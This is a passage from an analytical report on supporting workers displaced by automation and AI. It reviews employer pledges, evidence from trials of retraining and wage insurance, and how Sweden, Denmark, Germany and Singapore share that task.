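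Between October 2025 and January 2026, Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts. Most of those affected in October had 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had said earlier in 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but he attributed the October cuts to a wish for fewer layers of management. The training programme and the layoffs may have involved mostly different people. If so, the company could have helped many of its workers while doing little for the ones it dismissed.

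In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools let smaller teams do more. Departing staff in the United States received 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health cover and $5,000. Block's workforce had roughly tripled during the pandemic, so AI may be a convenient explanation for reversing that hiring.

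Block's severance pay was generous by American standards, and cash may well be more useful to a software engineer than a training course. But the Swedish closures showed that a standard payment can leave some people with far less than they need.

### What employers say they will do

In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, a survey of more than 1,000 large employers around the world, 77 per cent planned to train existing staff to work alongside AI. About 47 per cent planned to move people from jobs that AI was disrupting into other parts of the business, and 41 per cent expected to cut staff where AI could do their tasks. The answers overlap, so many employers that planned to retrain staff also expected to cut jobs. The survey included no question on whether the people retrained would be the ones kept.

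Surveys of what firms have done are more useful than surveys of what they plan to do. In September 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that only 1 per cent of service firms using AI in its region had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, down from 10 per cent a year earlier. Far more had retrained staff, but 13 per cent expected AI layoffs in the following six months. Both surveys rely on managers' accounts, and layoff figures do not count posts that firms left unfilled.

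### Whether promises change behaviour

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that companies should serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement, which 181 chief executives signed, mentioned training employees for a changing world.

For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their board had not approved it. Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that a chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company treated its workers would have asked the board first. In a later paper they read the governance documents of more than 100 signatories. Many had revised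 them since 2019, but most had kept the commitment to put shareholders first.

They also studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider employees' interests. Executives negotiated higher prices for shareholders and often benefits for themselves, but rarely protection for employees against layoffs after the sale. This is stronger evidence than the paperwork because the executives had real power to protect workers. A buyer that plans to cut costs is a serious threat to staff, and the seller can ask for limits before signing.

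Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that signatories had broken labour and environmental rules more often than other firms in the same industries. The finding covers conduct before the statement as well as after it, so it is better evidence of what kind of firms signed than of whether signing changed their behaviour.

The economist Colin Mayer replied that Bebchuk and Tallarita had mostly shown the weakness of voluntary promises under existing company law. He argued that firms could behave differently if the law required them to state a purpose and made directors answerable for it. Another reply is that a board doesn't need to approve a statement of what the company already does. Bebchuk and Tallarita rejected this because the companies' own documents gave shareholders priority. Neither reply includes evidence that the signatories treated displaced workers better than other companies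 did.

### When companies do help

In 1964 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Case Studies of Displaced Workers* described five sets of layoffs in which new technology had played some part. Four of the employers had taken no steps to prevent layoffs, such as leaving jobs unfilled when people left. The help they gave afterwards varied with managers' attitudes, past relations with the union, and the union contract.

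The fifth employer, an oil refinery, stopped hiring more than three years before its first layoffs and made more than half of its planned cuts that way. It also offered extra money to workers over 51 who retired early. One in six of the workers who lost their jobs took the offer, which saved the same number of jobs for younger colleagues.

Most of the generous cases came from union contracts. From 1965, employers at the port of New York cut the minimum gang of dockers from 20 men to 17 over two and a half years. In return they guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to every docker who worked regularly, and later raised this to 2,080 hours. The two sides reached the deal only after a long strike and government intervention. Such help goes to union members, and only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers now belong to a union.

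A shortage of workers also gives employers a reason to train. In 1956 American plumbing contractors and the plumbers' union agreed on a shared training fund, and each contractor paid into it according to the hours its staff worked. The contractors needed people who could handle new technology such as atomic power plants. By the end of the 1960s more than 80,000 qualified plumbers and pipefitters had taken a course. Sharing the cost avoided the problem of one company paying to train workers whom a competitor then hired, but the fund helped people in a growing trade.

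Companies can sometimes help their workers at little expense. When the Bell telephone companies introduced direct long-distance dialling, they began planning up to two years ahead, stopped hiring permanent operators about a year before the change, and filled the gaps with temporary staff. So many operators quit each year that the companies had to lay off only a few. Much of the harm fell on applicants who would otherwise have become operators.

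Reputation also gives companies a reason to help displaced workers, at least while the public is watching. Ford won praise for its retraining program at Milpitas, and General Motors wanted the same. But a company can win that praise by reporting how many workers enrolled, and it gains little by paying researchers to find out years later that those workers earn less than before. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that too few rigorous evaluations existed to tell whether retraining helped displaced workers.

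### Whether companies owe it

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument against such a duty in 1970. He argued that an executive who spends company money on social aims is spending money that belongs to shareholders or would have gone to customers or staff. On this view, Armour had paid its workers the agreed wage and owed them nothing more unless it had promised more. If society wants to support displaced workers, the argument goes, voters should decide how and pay for it through taxes.

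There is still a good case that companies have a duty to the workers they displace, and it does not depend on charity. Armour's workers had spent years learning jobs that hardly any other employer needed. The company benefited from their skills, and then from the machines that made those skills worthless. An employer that encourages people to depend on it, then profits from ending the arrangement, seems to owe them more than a stranger would. This argument applies best to long-serving staff with narrow skills and hardly at all to recent hires.

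Relying on employers to repair the harm also misses workers at rival firms. Suppose a town has two bakeries, and one buys a machine that lets it halve its prices. It keeps all its staff, and the other bakery closes. The workers who lose their jobs are as badly off as if their own employer had bought the machine, but the bakery that bought it never employed them, and the one that employed them has no money. These workers get nothing if help is something an employer owes. If help depends on need instead, they have the same claim as anyone else, and the state is better placed to meet it.

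One way to divide the duty is to assign the employer what only it can do. Before a closure, only the company knows the date, which jobs will go and which vacancies it has elsewhere. Telling workers early may lead some of the best to leave too soon, but it costs the company much less than severance pay. Friedman's argument has less force here because notice takes little from shareholders. Notice also gave the public agencies in Armour's towns time to assess the workers' skills and arrange courses before the plant shut.

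## Trials of retraining and wage insurance

Armour's committee did not randomly assign its applicants to training, but researchers have since run randomised trials of several American training programmes. A few programmes raised pay by about a third, and others made no detectable difference. Where there was no random assignment, economists have looked for rules, such as an age limit, that split similar people into groups almost by chance.

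### Why before-and-after figures mislead

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 governs most federally funded job training in the United States. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed 23 million records of people who used WIOA services between 2017 and 2023. (Jacobs works at Google DeepMind.) Of the trainees with complete records, 76 per cent earned more after training than before, adjusted for inflation.

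That figure could look good even if the courses were useless, because people tend to enrol just after their pay has fallen sharply. Suppose a cashier normally earns $7,000 a quarter, loses her job, earns $3,000 in the quarter before she enrols, and is back at $6,500 a year later. Her earnings have more than doubled, but she might have found the same job without the course. Economists call the fall before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip. In 2023, trainees had earned about half as much before the programme as people who used WIOA services but did not train, so their earnings had more room to recover.

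The records also leave out people who found no work. Jacobs and Canedy needed wages and occupations from before and after the course, but had this information for only 7.6 per cent of trainees, partly because many local offices do not report occupations. People who sign up for months of classes may also be more determined than those who don't, and might have done better anyway.

Staff can avoid these problems by choosing at random which applicants get a place. Those offered a place and those refused will then be about equally determined and will have had similar dips in pay. Researchers compare everyone who was offered a place, including those who dropped out, with everyone who was refused, so a programme can't improve its result by losing its weakest students, as it could in Armour's figures for Fort Worth.

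### Sectoral training

Sectoral training prepares people for jobs in one industry, and staff plan it with employers there. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four sets of random-assignment trials, with 6,465 participants in total. The programmes combined technical courses with coaching in how to get and keep a job, help finding one, and support afterwards. The table covers the three evaluations that followed people for five years or more.

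| Programme | Participants and training | Early gain in earnings | Latest gain in earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (New York, Tulsa, north-east Ohio) | Low-income adults; mostly courses of a few weeks to a few months in IT, manufacturing, transport, health or environmental clean-up | 14% in year 2 | 12% in about year 6 | $4,459 to $7,527, net |
| Project QUEST (San Antonio) | Mostly Hispanic women; one to three years of college courses for health jobs | None until year 3, then 21% by year 6 | 15% in year 11 | About $10,500, plus the colleges' own costs |
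| Year Up (several US cities) | People aged 18 to 24; six months of classes and a six-month internship, mainly in IT and finance | 39% in year 2 | 34% in year 5 | $23,135, net |

The net costs are the programme costs minus what people who were refused a place spent on similar services elsewhere. The fourth evaluation, which began in 2003, found an average gain of 29 per cent in year 2 across three programmes, but did not follow people beyond that year.

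These gains were large and lasted, whereas the gains from older American training schemes usually faded. People earned more mainly because they got better jobs. WorkAdvance raised participants' earnings by 13 per cent but the number of quarters they worked by only 5 per cent. It also raised the share working in the industry they had trained for from 21 to 45 per cent.

The choice of industry mattered a great deal. Per Scholas, the WorkAdvance provider that taught IT in New York, raised average earnings in years 2 and 3 by $4,877 a year, or 31 per cent. Over five years its participants gained $28,661 each, at a net cost of $4,459. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up, which paid about the same as the jobs they could already get. Its participants gained nothing, although it was the most expensive of the four providers.

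The percentage gains can overstate how much these programmes would help a displaced factory worker. Applicants whom Per Scholas turned away by lottery earned an average of $15,769 a year, counting people with no work, while those it accepted earned about $20,600. For a machinist who used to earn $50,000, earnings at that level would be a pay cut of almost 60%.

The programmes also screened applicants carefully before randomly assigning them. Depending on the provider, WorkAdvance required reading and maths at between sixth- and tenth-grade level, a drug test, or a high-school diploma. It also expected applicants to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably discouraged the less motivated. The results are therefore reliable for the kind of people who passed the screening, but Katz and colleagues leave open whether the same training would work with looser entry rules.

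The evidence is even thinner for older displaced workers. Year Up took nobody over 24, and the other programmes served low-income adults, more than three-quarters of whom were Black or Hispanic. None of the four evaluations was designed to study people who had lost a well-paid job late in their careers. Project QUEST's participants earned less than the comparison group for two years and clearly more only from year 4, so someone who enrolled at 60 would have little time to benefit before retiring.

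Several later trials of sectoral training had worse results. Three programmes that gave people six to eight months of training for health jobs produced no detectable gain in earnings within three years, although training for manufacturing jobs in Illinois raised earnings by 28 per cent in year 2. Applicants who were refused a place in the health programmes often found similar training elsewhere, and the health jobs seem to have paid less than those Project QUEST aimed for. The four best-known evaluations of sectoral training give too favourable a picture of its effects.

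A federal innovation fund and private donors paid for WorkAdvance. San Antonio's city government has been a major funder of Project QUEST, whose students attended public colleges. Year Up covered more than half of its spending by charging companies for the interns they hosted. In the other programmes, employers mainly advised on the skills they needed and were willing to consider the graduates. In Milwaukee, an association of employers and unions ran the programme and designed two- to eight-week courses around particular employers' requests. Participants' earnings there rose by more than a quarter.

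### The general federal programmes

Most Americans who turn to the government for training get something different. About 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or roughly $2,500 each. They choose among more than 75,000 courses without comparable information on how earlier students did. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant. In 2023–24, less than 10 per cent of the training was paid on-the-job training, and 2 per cent was apprenticeships.

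The federal government began a trial of these services in 2011, under the law that preceded WIOA. In 28 local areas, staff divided job-seekers at random into three groups. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, another could also get personal help from an adviser, and a third could get both, plus money for training. Personal help raised earnings, but the offer of training money did not raise them further in the first 30 months. Many people who were not offered the money found a course anyway, so the trial compared more training with less. Even so, Katz and colleagues note that the gains from the best sectoral programmes were larger.

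Older workers seem to get the least from the federal system. Jacobs and Canedy's index combines changes in pay with changes in how routine a person's work is. By this measure, 65 per cent of participants aged 20 to 24 improved, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 60 to 64. These figures have the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison, but they leave out people who found no work, which probably makes the older group look better than it should.

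The services did little to move people out of work that machines could take over. About 27 per cent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry. Only about 5 per cent received formal training. The most common job among them was driving a heavy truck, which Jamie Dimon had used as an example of displacement.

Jacobs and Canedy conclude that programmes led by employers do best. On their index, 71 per cent of people who did an apprenticeship or a course tailored to an employer improved their position, against 58 per cent of people who did no training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because apprentices already have an employer who wanted them, and "job readiness" courses, which teach general habits for finding and keeping work, scored slightly higher, at 73 per cent. Jacobs and Canedy also warn against reading the differences as effects of the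 training.

### Lenient and strict investigators

From 1962 to 2022 the United States had a separate programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs to imports. It paid for retraining and, in later years, for up to three years of unemployment benefits while people studied. The federal government bore the cost, about $27,000 for each worker helped between 2009 and 2022, and employers did not have to contribute.

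For a long time, most experts thought Trade Adjustment Assistance had failed. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes the most widely cited evaluation, which the research firm Mathematica published in 2012. Mathematica compared people in the programme with similar unemployed people outside it. After four years, participants had caught up with the others, but they had lost so much pay while studying that Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Four years may be too short to judge a long course, and this period included the Great Recession. Participants may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see.

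*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) avoids that last problem. Before workers could get help, a Department of Labor investigator had to decide whether imports had caused their layoffs. Some investigators approved many more cases than others did in the same industry, and cases were assigned to them largely by chance.

For example, suppose one investigator approves 80 per cent of furniture factories' cases and another approves 60 per cent. If the cases are otherwise alike and the first investigator's workers go on to earn $2,000 more on average, the extra approvals must be the reason. Those approvals gave help to another 20 per cent of the workers, so the help raised their earnings by about $10,000 each on average ($2,000 ÷ 0.2).

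Using 20 years of cases, Hyman estimated that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 while training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. But the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the end of the decade. The gain faded only in states where training was short, which suggests that longer courses had more lasting effects, though states with longer courses may have differed in other ways.

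I would not treat the two studies as equally convincing.

Hyman's comparison is less likely to be biased by hidden differences between workers, but it covers only borderline cases, where a different investigator could have made a different decision.

The programme's worst failing was that it reached too few workers. Officials approved none of the applications they received in its first six years. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports destroyed up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. It also excluded people who had lost their jobs to machines, so investigators had to work out whether trade or technology was to blame.

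### Wage insurance at the age of 50

The same programme offered some older workers wage insurance, which needed no retraining. From 2009, someone aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference between the old wage $w_0$ and the new wage $w$ for up to two years:

$$\text{income} = w + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_0 - w)$$

A worker who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Total payments could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000. Dimon's truck driver, going from $120,000 to $25,000, would have reached the limit in less than three months, and would have qualified only if imports had caused the job loss.

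In theory, the subsidy gets people back to work by making any job offer worth more to them, so they search harder and accept lower wages. But they may settle for a poor job and be stuck with it when the subsidy ends.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested this with records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are similar, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 probably comes from the insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work, so the researchers also measured the change at 50 among workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed. If employment rose by 6 points at age 50 among approved workers and fell by 3 points among rejected ones, for example, the effect of wage insurance would be 9 points.

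Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years after a layoff. This effect had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. That was a gain of about 26 per cent over the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The researchers found no sign that people took worse jobs, and no difference in the effects by sex, race or schooling.

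The insurance also paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. Employers contributed nothing and did not know which applicants were eligible.

Wage insurance still left most of the harm unrepaired. The researchers' figures imply that these workers had earned about $45,000 a year before the layoff. Even those eligible for the insurance earned only about half of that, on average, over the next four years. People under 50 and people who did not find a job could not get it.

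The comparison is also between two kinds of help, since workers just under 50 could get retraining and long unemployment benefits. Retraining delays a return to work, and four years may be too short for its benefits to appear. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and the programme's training might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Even so, a 58-year-old may be better off earning sooner.

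Evidence from other schemes is less encouraging. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of the difference between old and new wages, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. A German scheme for workers over 50 required them to apply before starting the new job, and few took part. An American pilot before 2009 also had a 26-week deadline and few users. These results suggest that strict conditions can exclude the people who most need help, because they are often the slowest to find work.

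Nobody knows how well wage insurance would work for millions of people. The American scheme paid only about 30,000 workers in 12 years. If employers knew that many applicants had a subsidy, they could offer lower wages and keep part of it (Liberty Street Economics, *Wage Insurance*, 2024). The government might then save much less, or nothing.

### Training for people in AI-exposed jobs

Language AI is too new for any of these studies to have measured its effects on displaced workers. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It matched about 108,000 people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only help with their job search. Soon after training, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain of roughly 14 per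 cent. The gain was about a third larger for trainees from less exposed occupations.

Trainees who aimed for a highly exposed job gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than the average for trainees from exposed occupations. The study's term "AI-intensive" means only that a job has a high exposure score. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that common examples among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The result is a reason to be wary of retraining a cashier as a clerk, but it does not show that learning to use AI lowers pay.

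In a later version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed work. The increase is encouraging, but employers were unusually short of staff for part of that time and may have hired people they would otherwise have rejected. Someone who leaves a call centre to drive a truck would probably count as moving into less exposed work, but driverless trucks could put that job at risk too.

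This was not a trial, and the matching may have missed differences between trainees and the people they were compared with. The researchers argue that chance partly determined whom caseworkers sent for training. But a good caseworker would send the people most likely to benefit, which would exaggerate the gains. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, which eases this worry. The study follows people for only three quarters after the programme, though, which may be too short to show whether the gains last, since those from trade assistance took years to fade.

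### Whether the better results need employers

The trials partly support the complaint that retraining has a poor record. Federal vouchers and several sectoral programmes in health care had poor results, but participants in Per Scholas, Project QUEST and Year Up were still earning more than the control groups years later. However, these three programmes selected motivated people, most of whom had never had a well-paid job. The best evidence on displaced workers is Hyman's study of trade assistance, in which the earnings gains faded.

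A successful trial can overstate how much a programme helps workers as a whole. If a trainee gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone outside the programme, the trial records a gain even though total employment has not risen. In a large French experiment, help with job-hunting displaced other applicants substantially where unemployment was high, but not where jobs were plentiful. Sectoral programmes reduce this risk by training people for growing industries. If AI shrank many office occupations at once, there would be fewer such industries.

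Public money alone has not been enough to make training work. The federal vouchers are well funded in total but involve employers little. Employers' money does not seem essential, since Year Up raised earnings with companies covering much of the cost, but Per Scholas and Project QUEST also did so with mostly public and charitable funding. The successful programmes all had staff who knew which skills local employers wanted, and employers willing to hire the graduates. None of the trials randomly varied the employers' role, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of the screening, the coaching or the choice of a well-paid industry.

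Wage insurance is different because it worked with public money and without help from employers. It requires only that some employer has a job open, even a badly paid one.

Letting employers design training by themselves also has drawbacks. Fear that rivals will poach trained workers discourages firms from teaching general skills. Katz and colleagues see a further risk that a course will fit one company's needs too closely, so that its graduates would struggle to find work elsewhere and the company could pay them less. The sectoral programmes tried to avoid this by preparing people for certificates that a whole industry recognises.

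## Countries where employers, unions and the state share the task

Swedish companies share the cost of coaching workers who lose their jobs. Under the agreement for private-sector office staff, every member company pays 0.55 per cent of its wage bill into a shared fund each year, whether or not it is automating or cutting jobs. For an employee earning SEK 35,000 a month, that comes to about SEK 190 a month, of which the state refunds about SEK 50. By contrast, Armour's fund for its meatpackers put the whole cost on one struggling firm.

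Denmark, Germany and Singapore also divide the work between employers, unions and the state, though in very different proportions.

### Sweden's job security councils

Unions for office workers won the first of these schemes in the early 1970s, because they thought the state employment service did too little for their members. About fifteen organisations, known as job security councils, now run the schemes and cover most of the labour market, according to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Transition support*. (The Confederation represents employers and is a party to the two largest private-sector agreements.)

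*Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson 2018) describes how TSL, the council for private-sector manual workers, operates. When a firm gives notice, the firm and the union apply to TSL together on the workers' behalf. If the firm has gone bankrupt, the union applies alone. The firm and the union choose a coaching company from TSL's approved list, and each worker gets a personal coach who helps with applications and interview practice and may arrange some training. Unlike a state caseworker, the coach can't stop a worker's benefits. More than 85 per cent of the workers Andersson studied had started coaching before their last day at work.

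Workers aged 40 or over also get cash under the 2022 rules the Confederation describes. Office staff receive a top-up that brings their unemployment benefit to 70 per cent of their old salary for up to 130 days. Manual workers get a lump sum, which is at most about SEK 56,000 for a 60-year-old.

These payments supplement a much larger state system. Sweden spends about SEK 59 billion a year on support for people between jobs, of which SEK 48 billion comes from a compulsory payroll contribution of 2.64 per cent. The councils' share is roughly a tenth. Employers and unions run the coaching, but the state secures most of the funding.

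Until 2022, workers whose employers had not signed an agreement received none of this support. That year, the state set up its own council for them at Kammarkollegiet, a government agency, and began the refunds so that companies already paying for a council would not also pay the full cost of the public one.

### Ninety per cent, or seventy-three

The two largest private-sector councils report that 90 per cent of the people who completed their programmes in 2022 found a "solution". A solution can be a permanent or temporary job, a long course or a new business.

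Official registers show less favourable results. Kammarkollegiet's *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*, published in February 2026, follows about 111,000 people who entered the councils' programmes from October 2022. Of those who started in 2023, 73 per cent were in work a year later. Among those the agency could follow for two years, the figure was 75 per cent. Only about four in ten had a permanent job when their support ended. Results also differed by the kind of job people had lost, as the table shows for those who started in 2023.

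| | Redundancy | End of a fixed-term contract | Job loss with special needs due to illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start of help | 78 days before the last working day | 1 day after | 2 days before |
| Never unemployed | 51% | 41% | 29% |
| Unemployed, then found work or a course | 38% | 46% | 41% |
| Unemployed, and had found neither by June 2025 | 11% | 14% | 30% |

Some of the people who were "never unemployed" had retired or gone on sick leave. Those who became unemployed and then found work were typically unemployed for three or four months. Redundant workers did best and got help earliest, but the early help may not explain their better results, because they were also healthier than the third group and many had more experience than people on short contracts.

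Andersson's study is a better test of whether the coaching works. Manual workers qualified only after twelve consecutive months with member firms, so Andersson compared people just above and just below that threshold, using mass layoffs from 2006 to 2012. The coaching had no detectable effect on whether people became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed or what they earned over the next two years, but it made their next job last considerably longer. The comparison is weak evidence about someone with 25 years at one plant, who has more to lose and probably needs more help. Still, many of the workers who found jobs through the councils would probably have found work without a coach.

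Early warning may matter more than coaching. Stockholm University's *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024) describes Swedish research that found longer compulsory notice reduced unemployment and led people to better jobs. However, some workers lose motivation once they know they are leaving.

Neither notice nor coaching protects everyone. SNS (2023), a Swedish research institute, concluded that older, low-skilled factory workers in sparsely populated areas suffered most from job loss, and that incomes fell permanently where layoffs were large for the local labour market. Kammarkollegiet's figures fit this. A year after starting, 28 per cent of former factory workers and 27 per cent of former service workers were out of work. After two years the service workers' figure had dropped to 22 per cent, while the factory workers' was still 27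 per cent. (The two-year figures cover fewer people, and some had retired.)

The next hard test is under way in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, where the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt. Nearly 5 per cent of the town's working-age residents entered the programme in the first half of 2025.

### Paying mid-career workers to study

The 2022 reform also created a state grant and loan for people who want to retrain in mid-career. The support covers up to 44 weeks of full-time study, and the amount depends on the pay the student gives up. Many of Armour's courses failed because students had nothing to live on, a problem the grant and loan solve.

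By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied for Sweden's transition study support (omställningsstudiestöd), and the student finance agency, CSN, had approved 23 per cent of the cases it had decided. At first, it refused most unsuccessful applicants because they did not meet the rules. Later refusals came because the money had run out or applicants had given up on their courses. According to CSN's *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025), men, people over 40, people born in Sweden and people who already had a long higher education were more likely than other applicants to succeed. By contrast, SNS's *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet* (2024) notes that less educated people, rural residents and workers in easily automated jobs suffer most when the economy changes.

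The scheme also pays many people who would have studied anyway. CSN surveyed its students and estimated that about half of those it paid in 2023 would otherwise have studied on ordinary student aid. The state gave that half SEK 289 million, while ordinary aid would have cost SEK 83 million. A third of all recipients said they would not, or probably would not, have studied without the scheme.

It is too early to know whether the courses raise pay. After inflation, the first students to finish earned 6.3 per cent less than before, but Swedish workers overall had lost slightly more. About half of the students had changed industry. The Swedish parliament has since simplified the rules and widened access for people working in occupations with staff shortages. A Riksdag budget document for 2026 allots SEK 7.3 billion to the scheme, six times what CSN paid out in 2024.

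### Denmark: easy dismissal, high benefits and compulsory programmes

Danish employers can dismiss staff cheaply and quickly. In return, workers who join an unemployment fund can receive up to 90 per cent of their previous pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years. Members' fees and general taxes fund these benefits, so the public pays most of the cost of a layoff and the firm pays very little.

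Benefits this high can give low-paid workers little financial reason to take a new job. If a cleaner earned DKK 20,000 a month and gets DKK 18,000 when she is out of work, a new job at her old wage would leave her only DKK 2,000 better off. Denmark therefore requires unemployed people to attend meetings, courses or work placements to keep their benefits. These may improve their skills, but they also take up time, which makes staying on benefits less attractive to anyone who could easily find work.

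Kreiner and Svarer argue in *Danish Flexicurity* (2022) that easy dismissal and generous benefits are not enough without compulsory programmes for the unemployed. They report that Denmark spends more on such programmes than any other OECD country.

Danish officials tested parts of the system in the winter of 2005–06 by choosing at random which newly unemployed people would get an early job-search course and frequent meetings. Graversen and van Ours (2008) found that half of the people chosen had left unemployment within 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the others. *Flexicurity and the Economic Crisis 2008‑2009*, an OECD working paper, reports that displaced Danes' income losses shrank after the mid-1990s, when the country shortened benefits and put more weight on these programmes. The losses shrank mainly because people found work sooner.

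The Danish system does less for people who never had a secure place in it. IZA World of Labor, which publishes summaries of labour research, notes that many young Danes start out with few qualifications in a country with few low-skilled jobs, and that employment is low among immigrants from poor countries.

Denmark is now loosening the compulsory part. After several parties campaigned to close the municipal job centres, a reform gave municipalities much more freedom, cut the budget and simplified the rules on sanctions, according to Larsen (2026). The reform was meant mostly to reduce cost and bureaucracy, not to respond to AI. *Lov om ændring af lov om en aktiv beskæftigelsesindsats*, the law that carries out much of the reform, ends the municipalities' duty to run job centres. Unemployment funds handle contact with their members for the first three months. DK Havenergi, a Danish news site,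 reports that unions wanted a permanent, larger role for the funds but got only a pilot scheme. In *The employment reform has a fundamental problem*, Signe Hald Andersen, a researcher at the ROCKWOOL Foundation, objects that the new system steps in too late.

### Germany's transfer companies

In Germany, the help workers get depends on their workplace. When a firm with more than 20 employees plans large cuts, its works council can insist on a "social plan" that compensates the people who lose out. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The plan may include severance pay and may also set up a transfer agency or transfer company.

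A transfer agency helps workers look for a new job while they are still employed. G.I.B. (2024), an employment consultancy owned by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, says this improves their chances. The employer pays for the help, and the Federal Employment Agency refunds half of the cost, up to €2,500 a person.

A transfer company hires redundant workers for up to a year and provides advice, training and trial placements with other employers. Each worker signs a contract with both the old employer and the transfer company, and usually gives up the right to challenge the dismissal in court.

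The Federal Employment Agency pays workers in a transfer company a wage replacement almost equal to unemployment benefit, and the old employer often tops it up to 80 or 85 per cent of previous take-home pay, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the German unions. For a childless machinist who used to take home €2,500 a month, the agency would pay about €1,500, and a top-up to 80 per cent would cost the firm another €500. Her year in the transfer company doesn't use up any of her unemployment benefit, which at 58 she could then draw for two more years. A transfer company can therefore give an older worker three years of income, but it can also become an expensive route to early retirement.

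Transfer companies have existed for decades, but evidence of their results is hard to find. When G.I.B. surveyed former participants, it noted that representative studies of what the companies achieve were still missing, and that most people judged them only by the share of participants back in work shortly afterwards. Like Armour's success rates, that figure lacks a fair comparison group. The best evidence on German works councils is indirect. Dauth and colleagues found that workers in areas with many robots tended to keep jobs at the same plant, but transfer companies serve workers who lose those jobs.

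Because the former employer pays the top-up, the scheme is weakest when that employer has no money. When the drugstore chain Schlecker went bankrupt in 2012, state governments failed to agree on guaranteeing a loan for a transfer company, so about 11,000 of its employees, most of them women, went without one.

### Singapore's councils and credits

Singapore relies much more on the state. Its SkillsFuture programme, which began in 2015, gives citizens aged 25 and over a credit of S$500 to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 the government added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over. Employers help to fund training through a levy of 0.25 per cent of each worker's monthly pay, up to S$11.25. Singapore had no general benefit for the unemployed until 2025, when it introduced SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support. The scheme pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lost a job involuntarily and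 had earned no more than S$5,000 a month.

Singapore's government, employers' federation and National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) also formed a council in April 2026 to deal with AI (Ministry of Manpower, *Formation of Tripartite Jobs Council*, 2026). It will work on training by sector and on help for the groups and occupations most at risk (Human Resources Online, *Newly formed Tripartite Jobs Council to support workers and businesses*, 2026). The government has set aside over S$400 million for companies that redesign jobs, retrain staff and adopt AI (Ministry of Manpower, *Written answer to PQ on safeguarding jobs amid AI-driven automation*). Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site, reports that NTUC wants the employers' federation to help lead a nationwide programme but had not yet asked for the extra public money.

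Of the four countries, Singapore has done the most in direct response to AI but has the least evidence of results. Gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026) says AI is "augmenting jobs – not replacing humans". That claim is as much a hope as a finding, and the manpower minister has acknowledged graduates' worries about entry-level jobs, according to People Matters, a human resources site. NTUC credits an earlier joint body with getting thousands of workers back into jobs during the pandemic, though some would have found work anyway because several industries were short of staff.

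### Who falls outside

People on short contracts get less in all four systems. In Sweden they make up about 14 per cent of employees but only 3 to 7 per cent of those who receive the councils' help after a job loss. Kammarkollegiet suggests that many don't know they can apply or don't meet the conditions. TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils* explains that Swedish firms must generally dismiss their newest staff first, although local unions can agree to exceptions. So the people most likely to lose their jobs are also the least likely to have worked the twelve months that TSL required.

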